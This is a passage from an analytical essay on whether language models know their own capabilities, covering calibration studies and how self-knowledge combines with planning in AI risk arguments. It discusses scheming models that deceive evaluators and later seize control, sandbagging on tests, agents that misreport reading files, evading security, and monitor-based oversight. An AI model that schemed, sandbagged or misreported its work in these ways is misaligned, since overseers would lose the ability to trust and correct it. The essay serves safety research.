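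The studies also measured different behaviour. Yoon and colleagues asked for a confidence rating, which a model can give without withdrawing its answer, whereas AbstentionBench required the model to express doubt or decline without being asked. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the reasoning models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, yet the models fail to decline the unsolvable ones. One would expect this behaviour from a reward that gives no credit for declining and ignores stated confidence.

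The doubt a model expresses unprompted is a poor measure of what it can report when asked. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Models hedged more than twice as often when they were wrong as when they were right, but the presence and strength of hedges separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56. When questions had missing context, models mentioned the gap or stated an assumption before answering in only 27 of 471 cases.

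The timing of the estimate matters most for planning. Yoon's models rated their confidence after working on the question. When the researchers interrupted the reasoning at different points, the ratings were more accurate the longer a model had reasoned. The researchers then edited one model's chains of thought on trivia questions. AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.73 when they removed the alternatives and changes of direction, and was 0.69 with no reasoning. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt contained three examples of this slower reasoning. One GLM model's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.80 without further training.

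The gain therefore came largely from working through the question, not from knowing in advance which questions the model could answer. This may also explain why the model that Damani and colleagues trained only for success gained nothing, since it averaged only 92 tokens per answer. An agent can't work through a week-long rewrite before deciding whether to begin it.

### Tests across generations

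Testing the timing claim requires comparing models of different ages and abilities. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman compares 17 models released since the start of 2024, using two games that don't require a model to describe itself.

The first is the delegation game described earlier. Ackerman measured how closely each model's decisions to answer or delegate tracked whether it had answered the same questions correctly in an earlier test. He controlled for visible clues to difficulty, such as topic and question length, because a model could use these without any sense of its own confidence. A score of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

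Newer and stronger models generally scored higher, and the trend was statistically clear on three of the four sets of questions. But no model scored above 0.3 on any set, and few did better than chance on all four, partly because a model's internal confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether its answer is right. For models whose answer probabilities were available, Ackerman could check whether they delegated when uncertain, and the best score on this measure was nearly 0.5.

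Some of the strongest models did poorly. GPT-5, which Ackerman tested without extended reasoning, may have had a useful sense of its confidence but learned to avoid handing over questions. Claude Opus 4.1's explanations for its choices often contradicted each other.

The second game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model is given a multiple-choice question from an earlier test and told that its previous answer, which it isn't shown, was wrong. To succeed, it must work out what it would have answered and choose something else.

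Models sometimes change their answers just because the prompt has changed, so Ackerman also ran a version in which the prompt said that the earlier answer had been lost. If $c_w$ is the share of answers that change after "wrong" and $c_l$ the share that change after "lost", the score is

$$\frac{c_w - c_l}{1-c_l}.$$

A model that changes 60% of its answers in the first case and 20% in the second scores 0.5. The best models scored about 0.5, and newer or larger models again tended to score higher.

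A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, picking implausible options or adding noise to its choices. Ackerman tested these explanations on the models whose probabilities were available. If a model anticipates its first choice and avoids it, it should usually pick its original second choice. In the earlier experiments in *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, GPT-4o did so for 73% of its changed answers to factual questions, compared with a third expected by chance. In the later paper, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both sets of questions.

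Even so, models changed their answers most often when they were initially uncertain. A model that could reliably predict its answers should find it easiest to avoid the ones it is confident in. Different models also did best in the two games, so the ability to judge one's chances and the ability to predict one's answer may develop separately.

Other measures show a less consistent trend. In the Python experiment by Barkan and colleagues, only the Claude models discriminated better as they became more capable. Variengien found that recent models misjudge their general ability. Kirichenko and colleagues found almost no difference in abstention between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters.

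A model that knows more than others of the same period can also be less likely to decline questions it can't answer correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests factual knowledge and allows models to decline. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but of the questions they did not get right, GPT-5 answered 81% wrongly instead of declining, and Grok 4 answered 64% wrongly. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% right, but it answered only 26% of the rest wrongly. This measure partly reflects how willing a model is to guess, since a model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%.

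More recent figures come from Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a leaderboard based on 2,500 very difficult questions, for which models also state their confidence. The weakest model listed gets 2.7% right, with a calibration error of 89 percentage points. The strongest gets 54.8% right, with an error of 39. Nearly all of the drop in error could come from giving more right answers rather than from better self-assessment, because a model that always stated 94% confidence would have an error of 91 at the lower accuracy and 39 at the higher one.

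It is fairer to compare models with the same accuracy. The leaderboard's second and third models both get about 46% right, but one has a calibration error of 20 points and the other 51. An August 2025 copy of the leaderboard, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page, lists a model with 20.3% accuracy and an error of 34 points. That is lower than the error of today's leader, which answers more than twice as many questions correctly. Developers can evidently improve either capability or calibration without improving the other.

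### What a correlation can show

Ackerman's games therefore give some support to the timing claim, but stated estimates give little. Even a strong trend would not show whether the learning claim is true.

Suppose a developer releases three models of increasing size. The added size raises their success rate at long tasks from 20% to 50% to 80%, and the AUROC of their success estimates from 0.60 to 0.65 to 0.70. Because size caused both improvements, giving the smallest model more practice at planning might raise its success rate to 50% but leave its AUROC at 0.60. More training data could also improve both abilities, since it may contain worked plans and discussions of what AI systems find difficult.

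Comparing many models gives less evidence than the number of models suggests. Ackerman's 17 models come from six developers, and models from one developer often share data and training methods, so they aren't 17 independent tests. Newer models also differ from older ones in several ways at once, including how developers taught them to express doubt. Ackerman suggests that this later training explains some of the differences between models of similar ability.

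None of these comparisons measured planning, either. They ranked models by release date, size or general ability, which only roughly indicate how well a model chooses subgoals or abandons a failing approach. Finding no correlation between planning ability and self-knowledge would also be hard to interpret. If training for helpfulness makes a model reluctant to delegate, its self-knowledge may grow with its planning ability without showing in its choices.

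A controlled experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would train identical copies of one agent on the same long tasks. Some copies would lose nothing by failing, while others could decline tasks and would be penalised for failed attempts. All of them would then estimate their chances on new tasks before starting. If the estimates improved equally in both groups, practice at planning would explain the gain, but if they improved only in the penalised group, the incentive would explain it. Mohamadi and colleagues ran a version of this experiment, but they used short logic puzzles instead of long tasks, and the models declined only after working on each puzzle.

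## What the link implies for the order in which AI abilities arrive

If self-knowledge and planning help each other, which arrives first depends partly on how much each helps the other. Several researchers argue that certain dangerous dispositions need both situational awareness and the ability to pursue goals over a long time. If they are right, a system with only one of the two may be safe to study, but its good behaviour is weak evidence of how a system with both would behave.

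### The argument from joint thresholds

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of difficult tasks, with rewards that depend largely on human judgement. Cotra assumes the company races to build the most powerful model it can and takes only basic safety measures. Alex becomes good at creative long-term planning and also learns how its training works and what its evaluators look for. Because people sometimes misjudge its work, Alex can earn more reward by deceiving them when they do than by always being honest. Cotra expects Alex to see this because it is a "skilled, situationally aware, creative planner". Alex appears safe as long as people can correct it, and tries to take control once it expects to succeed.

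The story requires a model that can both plan and understand its evaluators. If a good planner knew nothing about its evaluators, it would have no reason to treat them differently from anything else in its environment. A model that understood them but couldn't plan might flatter them, but it would not wait months for a better opportunity.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) breaks a similar argument into parts. Scheming here means performing well in training to gain power later. A schemer has to understand that it is a model in training and know what the training rewards. It has to care about what happens after the episode (the period whose results can affect its reward). It also has to believe that doing well now will give it, or other AI systems, more power later. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware model that is somewhat more capable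 than humans and trained with standard methods on long real-world tasks.

The order matters in Carlsmith's account because training can correct a long-term goal more easily before the model becomes aware of its situation. Suppose the coding agent earns reward for each day's repairs but has come to care about the state of the library next year. It spends hours on notes for future maintainers, repairs less, and earns less reward, so training weakens the goal. If the agent knows how its training works, it can skip the notes until training is over. It then earns full reward, so training no longer weakens the goal. Carlsmith therefore suggests shaping a model's goals before it becomes situationally aware, which requires developers to detect when it gains that awareness.

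Experiments on systems that lack one of the abilities can't show whether this would work. In *AI safety seems hard to measure*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes this as the "lab mice problem", in which researchers want to know how AI systems with more human-like abilities will behave but can only experiment on weaker ones.

### Gradual abilities and sudden behaviour

One reply is that neither ability arrives all at once. Cotra describes situational awareness as a spectrum that runs from characters in video games through mice and dogs to schoolchildren. A dog may steal food only when nobody is looking, without any idea of how people trained it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith adds that existing agents have many of the kinds of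 agency and motivation that power-seeking requires. Researchers can therefore study partial versions of both abilities together, and may not have to choose between safe, uninformative systems and dangerous, informative ones.

Researchers can also learn from misbehaviour that involves no long-term plan. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes bad behaviour that seems to come from drives and habits instead of coherent goals. The post attributes this behaviour mainly to poor training incentives for tasks that are hard to check, and argues that it would eventually be catastrophic if developers didn't fix it. Researchers can study those incentives in systems that could never carry out Alex's plan.

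This reply is convincing about abilities but less so about behaviour, because an ability can improve smoothly while the behaviour that depends on it changes suddenly. Suppose an agent will attempt a forbidden action only if it thinks its chance of success is above 70%, and its true chance over four successive versions is 50%, 60%, 68% and 72%. If the agent judges its chances accurately, the first three versions never try and the fourth does. If its estimates are off by 25 points in either direction, some copies of the first version will already try, and about half of those attempts will fail. Accurate self-assessment therefore makes the earlier versions less informative, because it removes these early, error-prone attempts.

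Google DeepMind has used a joint threshold in a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The company argued that a misaligned AI would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm, and that Gemini lacked at least one of them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined this argument, each working about a day a week for three months.

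The reviewers found that the sources cited for the awareness requirement supported only a weaker claim, that awareness is a matter of degree and relevant to safety. They also looked for cases of severe harm that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of at least \$2 billion in the UK alone. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over \$460 million. That is below the reviewers' \$1 billion threshold for severe harm, so CrowdStrike is the better example. Both were accidents, so they don't show that an AI could do such damage deliberately without anyone noticing its intentions first. But they do show that one change in the wrong place can cause severe harm, and an agent that needs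 only one change has much less to hide.

The reviewers' most practical objection is that the safety case holds only as long as AI systems lack certain abilities. Developers are working to create those abilities, because situational awareness and some of the abilities that underlie stealth make AI products more useful.

### A toy model of growth

How long one ability lags behind the other depends partly on whether the other speeds it up. In a simple model with invented numbers, planning grows by 1 unit a year and self-knowledge by 0.5, both start from zero, and each begins to matter at 10 units. Without any link, planning reaches that level in year 10 and self-knowledge in year 20.

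Now suppose that planning helps self-knowledge, which gains an extra 0.1 a year for each unit of planning. In year 6, for instance, it grows at a rate of 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 a year. After $t$ years, self-knowledge is

$$K(t) = 0.5t + 0.05t^2,$$

which reaches 10 in year 10, at the same time as planning. If the help runs the other way, planning gains an extra 0.1 a year for each unit of self-knowledge, and its level is

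$$P(t) = t + 0.025t^2,$$

which reaches 10 after about 8.3 years. Self-knowledge still takes 20.

| Direction of help | Planning arrives | Self-knowledge arrives | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 |
| Planning helps self-knowledge | Year 10 | Year 10 | 0 |
| Self-knowledge helps planning | Year 8.3 | Year 20 | 11.7 |
| Each helps the other | Year 7.7 | Year 9.3 | 1.6 |

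The gap between the two arrival times shrinks if the link speeds up the slower ability and grows if it speeds up the faster one. A strong enough boost to the slower ability can reverse the order. If each unit of planning adds 0.2 a year to self-knowledge instead of 0.1, self-knowledge arrives in year 7.8, before planning does.

The joint-threshold argument depends on when the slower ability arrives, because only then does a system have both. When self-knowledge helps planning, that date stays at year 20 and the period with planning alone gets longer. When planning helps self-knowledge, the date comes ten years earlier and researchers no longer get a period with planning alone. Even at a fifth of the original strength, or 0.02 a year per unit of planning, this help makes self-knowledge arrive in year 15.3 instead of year 20.

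Real progress is less smooth than this, because developers release models in steps and can train self-assessment directly. In the version without a link, self-knowledge is at 6 units in year 12 and needs eight more years to gain the remaining 4. A training project that added those 4 units would close the gap in one release.

### Which ability leads now

Planning ability probably develops before accurate self-assessment. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) cites evidence that the ability of frontier models to complete long tasks is growing exponentially. Self-assessment has no comparable record of progress. Results across model generations are mixed, and several coding agents that Barkan and colleagues tested grew more confident while they were failing.

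The comparison is rough because completing long tasks takes skill at each step as well as planning, and there is no common scale for the two abilities. Many of the most careful measurements of self-assessment are also of models released in 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better.

There is also little evidence about whether self-knowledge helps planning or planning helps self-knowledge. Ngo and colleagues gave a reason to expect that training on real choices would teach models what they can do, but training that rewards only success has mostly either failed to improve the accuracy of their stated confidence or made it worse. Penalizing failure did teach models to decline selectively, but only on short problems. In the other direction, training in self-assessment has made some small models better at mathematics, and estimates of success have helped an agent choose what to practise.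 No experiment has shown either effect on week-long projects.

There is slightly more evidence that self-knowledge helps planning than the reverse, which would widen the gap between the two abilities. I would not put much weight on this, because the incentives in training may change. A failed week of programming uses far more computation than a failed attempt at a short puzzle, so developers who train agents on longer work have a growing reason to penalise hopeless attempts. With such penalties, agents would learn about their own capabilities by practising planning, which would speed up the slower ability.

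Direct training could have the same effect sooner. Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve rapidly in future models. Sudden improvement on every kind of task seems less likely, because the small models Yax and colleagues trained judged their accuracy well only on questions close to their training questions. An agent might learn to predict whether it can repair software years before it can predict whether it can run a company.

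### Knowing one's abilities and recognising a test

The toy model treats self-knowledge as a single quantity, but capability self-knowledge is only one part of situational awareness. Carlsmith gives the example of a robot butler, which has to know where its body is, what time it is and which tasks it can do. *AI Deception* (2025) lists self-knowledge and situational awareness separately among the preconditions for deception, alongside long-term planning. A model may know what it can do without knowing whether someone is testing it, and the reverse is also possible. The combinations pose different problems for the people who test an agent:

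| | Can tell a test from real use | Can't tell a test from real use |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows what it can do** | It can behave well in tests and act elsewhere only when it is likely to succeed. | It chooses feasible plans, and tests reveal how it chooses them. |
| **Misjudges what it can do** | It can hide its intentions in tests, but it will often fail when it acts on them. | It attempts things it can't do, in tests as well as in real use. |

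Researchers therefore can't use a measurement of one kind of knowledge as a substitute for the other. A model whose success estimates are poor might still recognise a test from its wording. If developers improved those estimates by penalising failed rewrites, the model would not necessarily get better at recognising tests. The two kinds of knowledge might still improve together if both benefit from the same general ability to draw conclusions about oneself, but researchers would have to demonstrate that separately.

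It is also unclear how much a model has to know about its situation before it becomes dangerous. Carlsmith points out that a model could start scheming without knowing which model it is or when it is running, because it could reason that doing well in training is a good strategy regardless. Tests that ask a model direct questions may also miss part of what it knows. *AI Deception* notes that models change their behaviour in response to context in ways that such questions don't capture.

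### The safety costs and benefits of better self-assessment

Better self-assessment makes an agent more effective at any action where failure is costly. Suppose that one in ten of the risky actions open to an agent would succeed, and that its first failure gets it shut down. If it picks an action at random, it succeeds 10% of the time. Now suppose its self-assessment approves 80% of the actions that would succeed and 20% of those that would fail. If it picks at random from the approved actions, it succeeds

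$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2} = 31\%$$

of the time. The agent has become three times as likely to succeed without improving at any of the actions. The calculation is the same whether it is moving a company's payments to a new system or working against the company.

Writers on AI power-seeking often assume that an AI knows what it can do. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* assumes that an AI's view of its chances is "at least decently well-calibrated". Current models may not meet that condition, and Barkan and colleagues think this limits the risk for now. They give the example of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 tasks but believes it can solve 90, and wants to score exactly 50. It picks 50 of the 90 at random, tries its best on those and fails the rest on purpose. It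 will solve only about 33, because it can't solve a third of the 90. Barkan and colleagues expect that current models would miss their targets by enough for evaluators to notice.

Accurate self-assessment can also discourage harmful actions, because security measures deter an agent only if it recognises how well they work. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith compares an AI's best option for seeking power with its best acceptable option. The comparison depends on the chance of success, how much the AI values success, what it would have to do along the way, and how bad failure would be. Suppose an agent would attempt a harmful action only if its chance of success were above 30%, and security measures have lowered the true chance to 5%. An agent that knows this won't try, but one that believes its chance is 40% will try and probably fail.

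Whether better self-assessment makes such an agent safer therefore depends on how strong the security is. Accuracy prevents attempts if the true chance of success is low, but gives an agent that had underestimated itself a reason to act if the chance is high. In both cases, overseers also lose information, since an agent that holds back because it expects to fail looks the same as one that doesn't want to do harm.

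Self-knowledge has more straightforward benefits for an agent that is trying to do its job. The agent can decline a rewrite that it would probably break, ask for help before a risky step, and tell its owner which parts of the result to check. These habits address ordinary unreliability, a danger that requires no hidden goals. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case note that it could cause severe harm too. An agent that knows it often gets configuration changes wrong could ask for a second check before a change reaches millions of computers.

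*Capability self knowledge is an alignment property*, an informal post by an independent researcher, goes further and argues that a model can't reliably stay within its limits unless it knows them. That is too strong as a general rule, because developers can enforce some limits from outside, for instance by withholding access to the payment system. Self-knowledge also doesn't guarantee honest reports, as shown by the agents that claimed to have read files they never opened.

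Developers may be able to get some of the benefits of capability self-knowledge without giving it to the agent. A separate monitor could learn from the agent's past attempts, refuse tasks the agent usually fails, and call a person when a run starts to go wrong. The agent would be no better at choosing when to act. Carlsmith similarly suggests that splitting useful agency into separate parts might make it safer, but warns that the same concerns apply to the combined agent. If the monitor passes its estimates back to the agent to improve its planning, the combined system has capability self-knowledge. Even if the monitor passes back only refusals, an agent that remembers them can gradually work out what it is bad at.
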